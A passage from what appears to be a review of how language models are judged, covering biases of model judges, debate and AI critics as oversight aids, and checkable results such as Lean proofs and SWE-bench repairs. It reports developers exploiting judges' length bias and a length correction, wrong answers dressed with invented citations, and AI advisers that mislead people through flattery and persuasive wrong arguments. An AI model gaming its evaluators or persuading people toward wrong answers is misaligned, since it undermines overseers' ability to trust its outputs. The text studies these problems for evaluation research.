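To measure this preference, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked model judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in another 30%. An early version of Claude was consistent in only 24% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. The test was hard because some pairs were so alike that a person would have struggled to choose between them.

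Current judges are mostly better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them and measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when shown the same pairs again in the same order, so a judge can be very consistent and still be badly biased.

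The average gap can be small even when many verdicts change. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed Opus 4.6's verdict on 12.6% of 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The two studies used different answers, but their results are compatible, because changes towards the first position and changes towards the second cancel out in an average. The double-order rule turns those verdicts into ties, which loses some information but doesn't favour either system.

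### Preference for length

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 lengthen them by adding a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did 9% of the time.

Recent findings conflict on whether model judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was close to zero for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called these ties. The padding score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter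 one.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The padding test is probably the better guide to bias, although 50 pairs is not many. The correlations are suspiciously small, because if stronger chatbots tend to write more, even a judge with no length bias should choose the longer answer somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used one set of instructions and switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

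None of the five judges simply preferred longer or shorter answers. When Soumik cut the end off an answer, they all preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Newer judges still differ. On maths problems designed to mislead judges with length, Yin and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Google's smaller Gemma 4. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text are misled more easily by length than by position.

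### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval, a test with a model judge, shows how much length can matter. It gives a chatbot 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own baseline 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

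Their correction resembles Arena's style control. For a chatbot m, a baseline b and a request x, they fit the formula

ln(odds that m wins) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The θ terms are the models' general strengths, and the last term accounts for some requests being harder than others. ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length has little effect on the verdict. To correct a win rate, the researchers set ΔL to zero and calculate the win rate the formula predicts for answers of equal length.

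The win rate for the detailed answers falls from 64.3% to 51.6%. Their odds of winning fall from about 1.80:1 to 1.07:1, so the extra length had multiplied those odds by roughly 1.7. This estimate treats the whole test as one comparison, whereas the real calculation averages over requests. The win rate for the concise answers rises from 22.9% to 41.9%. They still lose more often than they win, perhaps because some left out something useful.

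After the correction, an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models trained on preferences fell. Dubois and colleagues say they would expect this if developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Developers can also exploit the correction for length. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving only some of its best ones whole. The formula attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a simpler method, asking one model for answers of different lengths, which moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

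### Preference for the judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. They couldn't tell whether the models were favouring their own answers, because the data were limited and both models also favoured some other models.

A model that votes for its own answer may be right. Even if the answer is wrong, the vote isn't necessarily favouritism, since a model that couldn't solve a problem will often fail to see what is wrong with its solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favouritism from this inability to spot errors. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model,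 and asked the judge to vote again.

On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B had a 28.3% average probability of voting for its own wrong answers and was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B had a 65.4% probability of voting for its own wrong answers, 23.3 points higher than for other models'. Overall, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after accounting for votes for other models' wrong answers, so most of it came from a general failure to recognise wrong answers.

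Most of these judges were older open models, and the remaining bias tended to be stronger in the larger ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that several leading models are good at telling better answers from worse ones but still strongly favor their own. So it would be unwise to use a company's model to judge its successor.

Judges may also favour models that write as they do. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that a judge's style and training data influence its self-preference. In a suggestive example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 marked models trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Training one small model on about 3,000 conversations raised its mark from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten, but its score on a knowledge test rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. A version trained on far more conversations scored 47.1 on the knowledge test,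 but GPT-4 gave it just 6.00. Some of the initial rise was deserved, because the original model barely followed instructions. But GPT-4 seems to have missed the smaller model's lack of knowledge, as crowd workers did when Gudibande and colleagues showed them imitations of ChatGPT.

Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in Dubois and colleagues' test, Mistral Large's win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5%. But it also gave rival models higher win rates, and still ranked itself third of five.

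### Formatting, confidence and authority

Some model judges choose formatted text more often than people do. Soumik showed judges the same content with and without headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Formatting had much less influence when one answer was wrong. Yin and colleagues used a language model to make wrong answers more appealing and right answers less so, then asked three current judges to choose the right answer. In the formatting test, wrong answers to maths problems had equations and neat step headings, while right ones were plain text. In the other two tests, wrong answers to factual questions had assertive wording in one and invented citations in the other. The table shows how often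 each judge chose correctly.

| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Assertive wording, against a hesitant right answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Opus was hardly ever misled by a confident tone, but it chose about one in five of the wrong answers that had fake citations. Gemma did no better than chance on those. Li and Aral found that people reading AI search results are also susceptible to false references.

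Warning the judges about false authority raised Opus's accuracy on the citation test to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%. These scores may overstate how well the warning works, because only wrong answers had citations in this test, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. A fairer test would also include correct answers with genuine references.

Asking Opus to review its own verdicts for bias corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 for the warning. When the review failed, Opus typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

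A label can sway a model judge even when the answer is unchanged. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as an ordinary person's, then those labelled as a model's. It also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. Gemini was less affected.

A plausible explanation can also make model judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, and 29.7% when a plausible explanation came with it. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations made them more accepting in general without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Longer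 explanations had a similar effect on the people Steyvers and colleagues studied. Two of the newer model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

### What agreement with people can show

The standard defence of model judges is that they agree with people. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to a set of 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while they agreed with each other 81% of the time. When GPT-4 disagreed with a human judge, the researchers showed that judge its explanation. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but a persuasive explanation could also lead people to abandon a correct verdict.

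Testing a model judge by its agreement with people assumes that the people are right. Suppose people choose the correct one of two answers 70% of the time. A judge that copied all their verdicts would agree with them 100% of the time but be right only 70% of the time, while a judge that was always right would agree with them only 70% of the time. A tester who chose the judge with the highest agreement would pick the less accurate one.

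Norman and colleagues tested the same model judges against human preferences and against separate labels for which answer was correct. GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 matched human preferences at similar rates, 83% and 85%, but GPT-4o matched the correctness labels only 67% of the time, compared with 96% for Opus. Measuring only agreement with people would have hidden nearly all of the difference in how well they judged correctness.

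The length correction has the same problem. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't control for length because people showed similar biases. Dubois and colleagues later supported their correction partly by showing that it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also like long answers, and the site didn't adjust for length at that time. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length more than voters did, or in different cases, but it doesn't show that the remaining agreement is about quality. Dubois and colleagues accept that voters may focus on surface features and call the Arena ranking a "silver standard". Similarly, WildBench, which uses a model judge, correlated at 0.95 with human ratings in Huang and colleagues' study, where voters usually chose the longer answer.

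In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and the early Claude agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 83% and 84% of the time, leaving out ties, yet these were the two judges that nearly always preferred lists padded with repetition. High agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore doesn't mean that a judge is assessing quality. Ordinary answers that look better usually are better, so a judge can rely on appearance and still agree with people. A developer who trains a chatbot against that judge may get answers that look better without being better.

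### Reference answers, rubrics and tools

Model judges do better when they are given something besides the two answers. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books that cost $280 in total, and two chatbots give totals of $115 and $295. GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own. But as a judge, it correctly calculated that the three kinds of book cost $100, $90 and $90, then added these up to $295 and declared the second chatbot right.

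In 20 verdicts on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. When the instructions told it to solve the problem before judging, it accepted a wrong answer six times, often because it copied a chatbot's mistake into its own working. GPT-4 did best when it solved the problem before seeing either answer and was then given its solution as a reference, accepting a wrong answer only three times. The solution was GPT-4's own work, but the chatbots' answers had not influenced it.

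A reference can also mislead a judge if it is incomplete. In a small experiment with 24 pairs, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that judges with an incomplete reference record missed errors they had caught with the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges again caught most of those errors, but they also raised false alarms again. These three seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on their own reading, without weighing one against the other.

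Soumik asked judges to use a rubric that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning separately, to reason step by step, and to judge each pair of answers in both orders. Together, these measures raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved less, and chance could explain their gains. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so the rubric may account for only a small part of the improvement. Judging in both orders also produces more ties, which count as agreement whenever the human verdict was a tie. Because the scores measure agreement with people, a higher score does not necessarily mean that the judges became better at recognising correct answers.

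Tools deal more directly with invented citations. A judge that could search for a cited study would have a good chance of finding that it doesn't exist, whereas a judge with only the text has to guess. Likewise, a judge that can run a program doesn't need to decide whether the code looks right. The judge's impressions matter less as such checks settle more of the verdict.

### Where model judges outperform lay raters

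The clearest direct comparisons between model and human judges come from tests of telling machines and people apart. Opus 4.6 was much better than Jones and Bergen's interrogators at spotting the machine, and GPT-5 was much better than ordinary readers at recognising its own answers. But the choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-4o called most of the machines human when it judged a Turing test.

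The best models probably also beat most lay raters at recognising correct answers. Opus 4.6 scored 96% in Norman and colleagues' correctness test, which included mathematics and programming problems that most people couldn't check. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people could barely tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions and methods were different, so this comparison doesn't show how large the models' advantage is. That would be easy to measure by giving lay raters and model judges the same pairs with known correct answers. Adding fake citations to half of the answers, right and wrong alike, would also show which group the citations mislead more.

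## Whether better judges reach different verdicts

If a chatbot succeeds because its judges are weak, its success should shrink when stronger judges replace them. Testers can improve the judging by choosing experts, giving judges practice or more time, paying them for accuracy, or helping them check the chatbot's work. If the chatbot's advantage disappears with better judges, the original judges' weaknesses probably caused it, but if it remains, either the work is good or the better judges miss the same flaws.

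### Recognising machine writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as National Geographic, and models wrote the other half to match the titles and lengths of the first.

Five people read the first 60 articles. Four of them never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, and did little better than guess. They caught 57% of the machine articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. The fifth, who edited models' writing every day, was nearly always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. On the first 60 articles, the five frequent users caught 93% of the machine articles on average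 and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

There were only five readers, and the first stood out only because of a high score, which could have been luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the other four's scores, because the researchers chose them for their backgrounds. If one person in five could do this well regardless of background, the chance that all four would is about one in 600.

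The less experienced readers wrongly took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, and they expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when machines make fewer. But they were nearly as confident as the experts (4.03 out of 5, against 4.39). The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when everyone quoted in an article sounded the same.

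In the live Turing tests, by contrast, people who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. This is partly because an article of several hundred words contains many more clues than the four or so short messages that a witness typically sent. The models in the Turing tests also had instructions to imitate a person, but this may matter less than it seems. Russell and colleagues asked their experts which clues they looked for, then told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority vote was still right about every one of those articles.

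The studies also measured skill differently. Jones and Bergen asked people how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user even if they had never corrected its prose. Some of the readers who did badly in the article study used models for other things. A trial round would probably identify expert interrogators better than a questionnaire.

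Even an expert with a proven record can rely on a clue that stops working. One of the five experts identified at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of the articles it wrote to avoid the clues experts look for. This expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, much as some interrogators seem to have done with GPT-4.5.

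The lay readers misjudged articles largely because they lacked skill, since other people could see the evidence they missed. The same may be true of the interrogators who picked GPT-4.5 as the human, but nobody has yet run that test with interrogators of proven skill.

### Literary quality

Recognising a machine's writing is a different skill from judging whether the writing is good. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. (The writers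 never judged their own work.)

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| Readers and system | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, ordinary models | 29% | 27% |
| Lay readers, ordinary models | 51% | 57% |
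| Trained writers, fine-tuned model | 74% | 58% |
| Lay readers, fine-tuned model | 80% | 70% |

The study reports most of these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio r is the odds of choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of choosing the person's. Because one of the two always wins, r is the square of the machine's ordinary odds, and its win rate is √r / (1 + √r). The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they preferred human writing by a little under three to one, not by the nearly eight to one that 0.13 would mean as ordinary odds.

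With the better system, trained writers chose the machine's passage for quality 58% of the time (95% interval roughly 52% to 63%), up from 27%. They still chose it less often than lay readers did, but the gap between the groups narrowed from 30 points to 12.

The trained writers seem to have been objecting to a real feature of the prose in the first round. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. The more strongly it flagged a passage in the first round, the less likely trained writers were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Lay readers did not mark such passages down. When fine-tuning removed the clichés, the trained writers changed their verdict, as good judges should when the work improves.

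This is fairly strong evidence of capability, at least for short passages. But the two rounds used different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. Literary quality also has no answer key. Trained writers agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on quality in the second round was 0.67, compared with 0.12 for lay readers. The writers were applying a common standard, but they may have learned it in the same classrooms, so lay readers who enjoyed the clichéd version weren't necessarily wrong.

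### Practice, time and pay

Practice seems to help judges who can check the facts themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. With web search but no AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after the same pool of workers had done more of these tasks. Some of the increase may have come from weaker workers dropping out.

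Students who read Turing test transcripts for Rathi and colleagues did not improve over 50 transcripts. They didn't find out which ones they had misjudged until the end, whereas a worker who finds a reliable source learns something about the answer along the way.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested how feedback affects people's trust in AI advisers. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, discussed five of them with an AI adviser and then answered those five again. Some advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded them 48% of the time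 and the helpful one 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

People who vote on chatbots usually get no such feedback, so someone could cast hundreds of votes and become fussier without becoming more accurate.

The evidence that extra time helps judges is weaker. When the Turing test was tripled to 15 minutes, interrogators still judged both models with a persona to be human more than 50% of the time. Judges need to know how to use the extra time, and the interrogators mostly made small talk. More time might have helped the judges in Wen and colleagues' study more, because they had a specific error to find.

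There is the least evidence that pay improves judging. Wen and colleagues' judges made many mistakes even with bonuses, but they might have made more without them. Jones and Bergen suggest adding incentives to future Turing tests.

### One adviser or two

Some judges lack the information they need, however much time they have. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created this situation deliberately in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they could not read. GPT-4-Turbo, which had the story, advised them. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, called debates, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

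People with no adviser were right 60% of the time. One adviser raised this to 78%, and two opposed advisers raised it to 88%. In an earlier study, people who could read the text scored 89% on similar questions.

The researchers also made advisers more persuasive, for example by best-of-n sampling, in which another model chose the most convincing of up to 16 arguments. When a language model was the judge, more persuasive single advisers made its verdicts less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In the verdict model, a persuasive single adviser adds appeal to whichever answer it defends. In a debate, the appeal on the two sides largely cancels out, and a skilled opponent can quote the passage that shows a claim is false.

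Letting people question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy, much as in the Turing tests.

Two later studies used topics closer to everyday life. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, to judge claims about Covid-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about ten little-known technologies and arranged for about half their judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The table shows the judges' accuracy without advice and then with it.

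| Study and judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% to 54% | 48% to 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

In the later studies, a single adviser did about as much harm as good. In Rahman and colleagues' study, advisers who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer. But when advisers were wrong, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it.

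Debate helped people in all three studies. In the most recent one, it raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. That gain is statistically significant, but with about 90 judges, 57.6% isn't reliably better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without giving them any prior beliefs. The models got about 85% to 93% of the claims right before reading a debate, so on this task, replacing the judge would have helped more than adding a debate. Among the models, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%.

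Khan and colleagues' larger gains probably depended on the genuine quotations. The researchers point out that without these quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues also note that debate does not consistently help when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

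A voter comparing two chatbots sees two answers, as in a debate, but neither chatbot has read the other's answer or pointed out its mistakes. If both make the same error, or one makes an error that the other doesn't mention, the voter is no better off than someone with a single adviser.

### Help with checking

When no one is arguing against an answer, an AI critic can list its faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for computer programs. Paid reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but they also reported more trivial problems and more nonexistent bugs. They removed some of its bad comments, so their reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own.

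The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had already rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer using the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic probably exposed real faults that the first reviewers had missed. But the comparison is uneven, because the 24% comes from answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed critiques that described nonexistent faults.

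Help can also mislead raters by telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, but only about 60% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. People working alone were right on 69.3% of those sentences, and people who saw only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found were right on 73.3%. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were not significantly more accurate than when working alone. They did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong.

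The team also showed people two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a very short form of debate. The write-ups did not make people more accurate, but people may have ignored them.

The most accurate method, which was right 91.3% of the time, was to accept the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and give the other sentences to several people, who saw the evidence but not the verdict. In the later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Testers therefore can't assume that help that makes beginners more accurate will do the same for experts.

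### When experts approve too

Expert approval is usually better evidence than lay approval, but experts can miss the same errors. McAleese and colleagues measured how many errors reviewers missed by paying programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and asking others to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or an ordinary version of ChatGPT. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote short reviews, though some also lacked knowledge of particular programming tools and some bugs were very hard to spot. Better programmers might have beaten the models, but OpenAI used reviewers like these to train ChatGPT.

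The researchers could detect the blind spot because they knew where the bugs were. Russell and colleagues also knew who had written each article, so they could show that the experts were right and the lay readers had missed real evidence. When trained writers approve of a fine-tuned model's prose, nobody has a list of hidden faults to check their verdict against. The model may write as well as the people it beat, or its passages may have faults that would show only over the length of a novel.

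Expertise also has to be relevant to the way a system fails. Knowing about paranoia did not help the psychiatrists who judged PARRY. Where a correct answer exists, a tester can check how reliable expert approval is by planting errors and counting how many the experts catch.

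## What AI systems achieve when no one's impression decides

Planting errors gives testers an answer key for work that normally has none. Some tasks don't need planted errors, because a correct answer is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. If language models could only make a good impression, they would fail at such tasks.

### Factoring RSA-896

A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering the primes from their product may take years of computing. RSA, a common form of encryption, depends on this difference. The company behind RSA once published a list of such products and challenged anyone to factor them. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number from that list. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found them on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

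Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, and neither Claude's tone nor Weis's taste in formatting affects the result. Part of the check can be done by hand. One factor ends in 919 and the other in 489. Since 919 × 489 is 449,391, their product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. A wrong pair might pass this partial check by luck, but the full product has to match all 270 digits.

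The multiplication doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Other people had written the original software, and few programmers have that much hardware to spare. Still, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) counts the result as the second factoring record in 16 days, after several years without one. The 2048-bit keys that many websites use are much longer and remain out of reach.

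### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs used to be checked only by expert readers, who can be wrong. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about formulas whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the output varies enough and the formula isn't too complicated, at least one input must noticeably influence the output. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer.

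In 2019, the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson wrote about it in a blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, and later added that they had retracted the proof because another mathematician had found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas (the smaller results that a proof is built from).

The proof checker Lean is meant to catch flaws in mathematical proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A human reader may accept a plausible step without checking it, especially when an eminent writer presents it as obvious, but Lean rejects the step unless the proof supplies the missing reasoning.

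In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with its own research software and an unreleased Claude model. The proof shows that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the formula's degree, a measure of how complicated it is. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation for other mathematicians.

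The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is an even better example because it made a bad impression. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released an AI-written proof with a Lean certificate on 6 October 2026, as one of 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards a proof for many years, called the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help. She thought it cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why they applied. At that point almost no human had understood it.

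That paper seemed to make no sense but was correct, so a judge marking it for clarity, or for how much it looked like good mathematics, would have marked it down. With ELIZA, the impression was wrong in the other direction, because its replies seemed to show understanding that wasn't there.

Some machine-written proofs are too long for anyone to judge by reading. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to produce a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take about 200 days.

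### What a certificate leaves open

Some human judgment is still needed. The newsletter writer mvidmar points out that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. If someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers but defines "prime" so loosely that every number counts, Lean will accept a proof of the resulting statement, which is true but worthless. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Two people can also write the statement separately and compare their versions.

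A certificate also doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Before its October release, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

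Failures matter for predicting how a model will do on the next problem, but much less for the argument about gullibility. Nobody guesses a proof that a computer accepts, although a student can guess a quarter of the answers on a multiple-choice test.

The critics' argument from ELIZA depended on the assumption that the programs were too simple to have the abilities people saw in them. That assumption is now untenable for language models in general. Marcus's doubts about their reasoning also look much weaker, at least in mathematics, though being able to prove a theorem is not evidence of common sense. But a model could have these abilities and still win votes mostly because of its tidy headings. In *RSI Arena*, voters' ratings rose while benchmark results barely changed.

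### Code that passes its tests

Most software isn't proved correct, so programmers write tests that run the code on chosen cases and compare the results with the right ones. As with Lean, charm doesn't affect the result, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program that works out the day of the week could pass a dozen tests and still be wrong for every 29 February if none of them used that date.

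SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models repair faults in real open-source projects and tests check whether the repairs work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review nearly 300 AI-written repairs. From these reviews, they estimate that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were only badly written, but others broke something else or didn't properly fix the fault.

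Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so the researchers also showed them human-written repairs that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. The estimate of one half adjusts for that rate, so fussiness or inconsistency doesn't explain it.

A smaller study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, supports the same conclusion. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks and passed the tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions was ready to use without further work. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the proportions may be out of date.

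In these studies, people were stricter than the automatic check. A maintainer has to work with bad code for years, while someone voting on a website loses nothing by choosing the worse answer. Maintainers also know the project. A repair that works today but will confuse the next programmer has a real fault that a test of the code's current behaviour can't detect.

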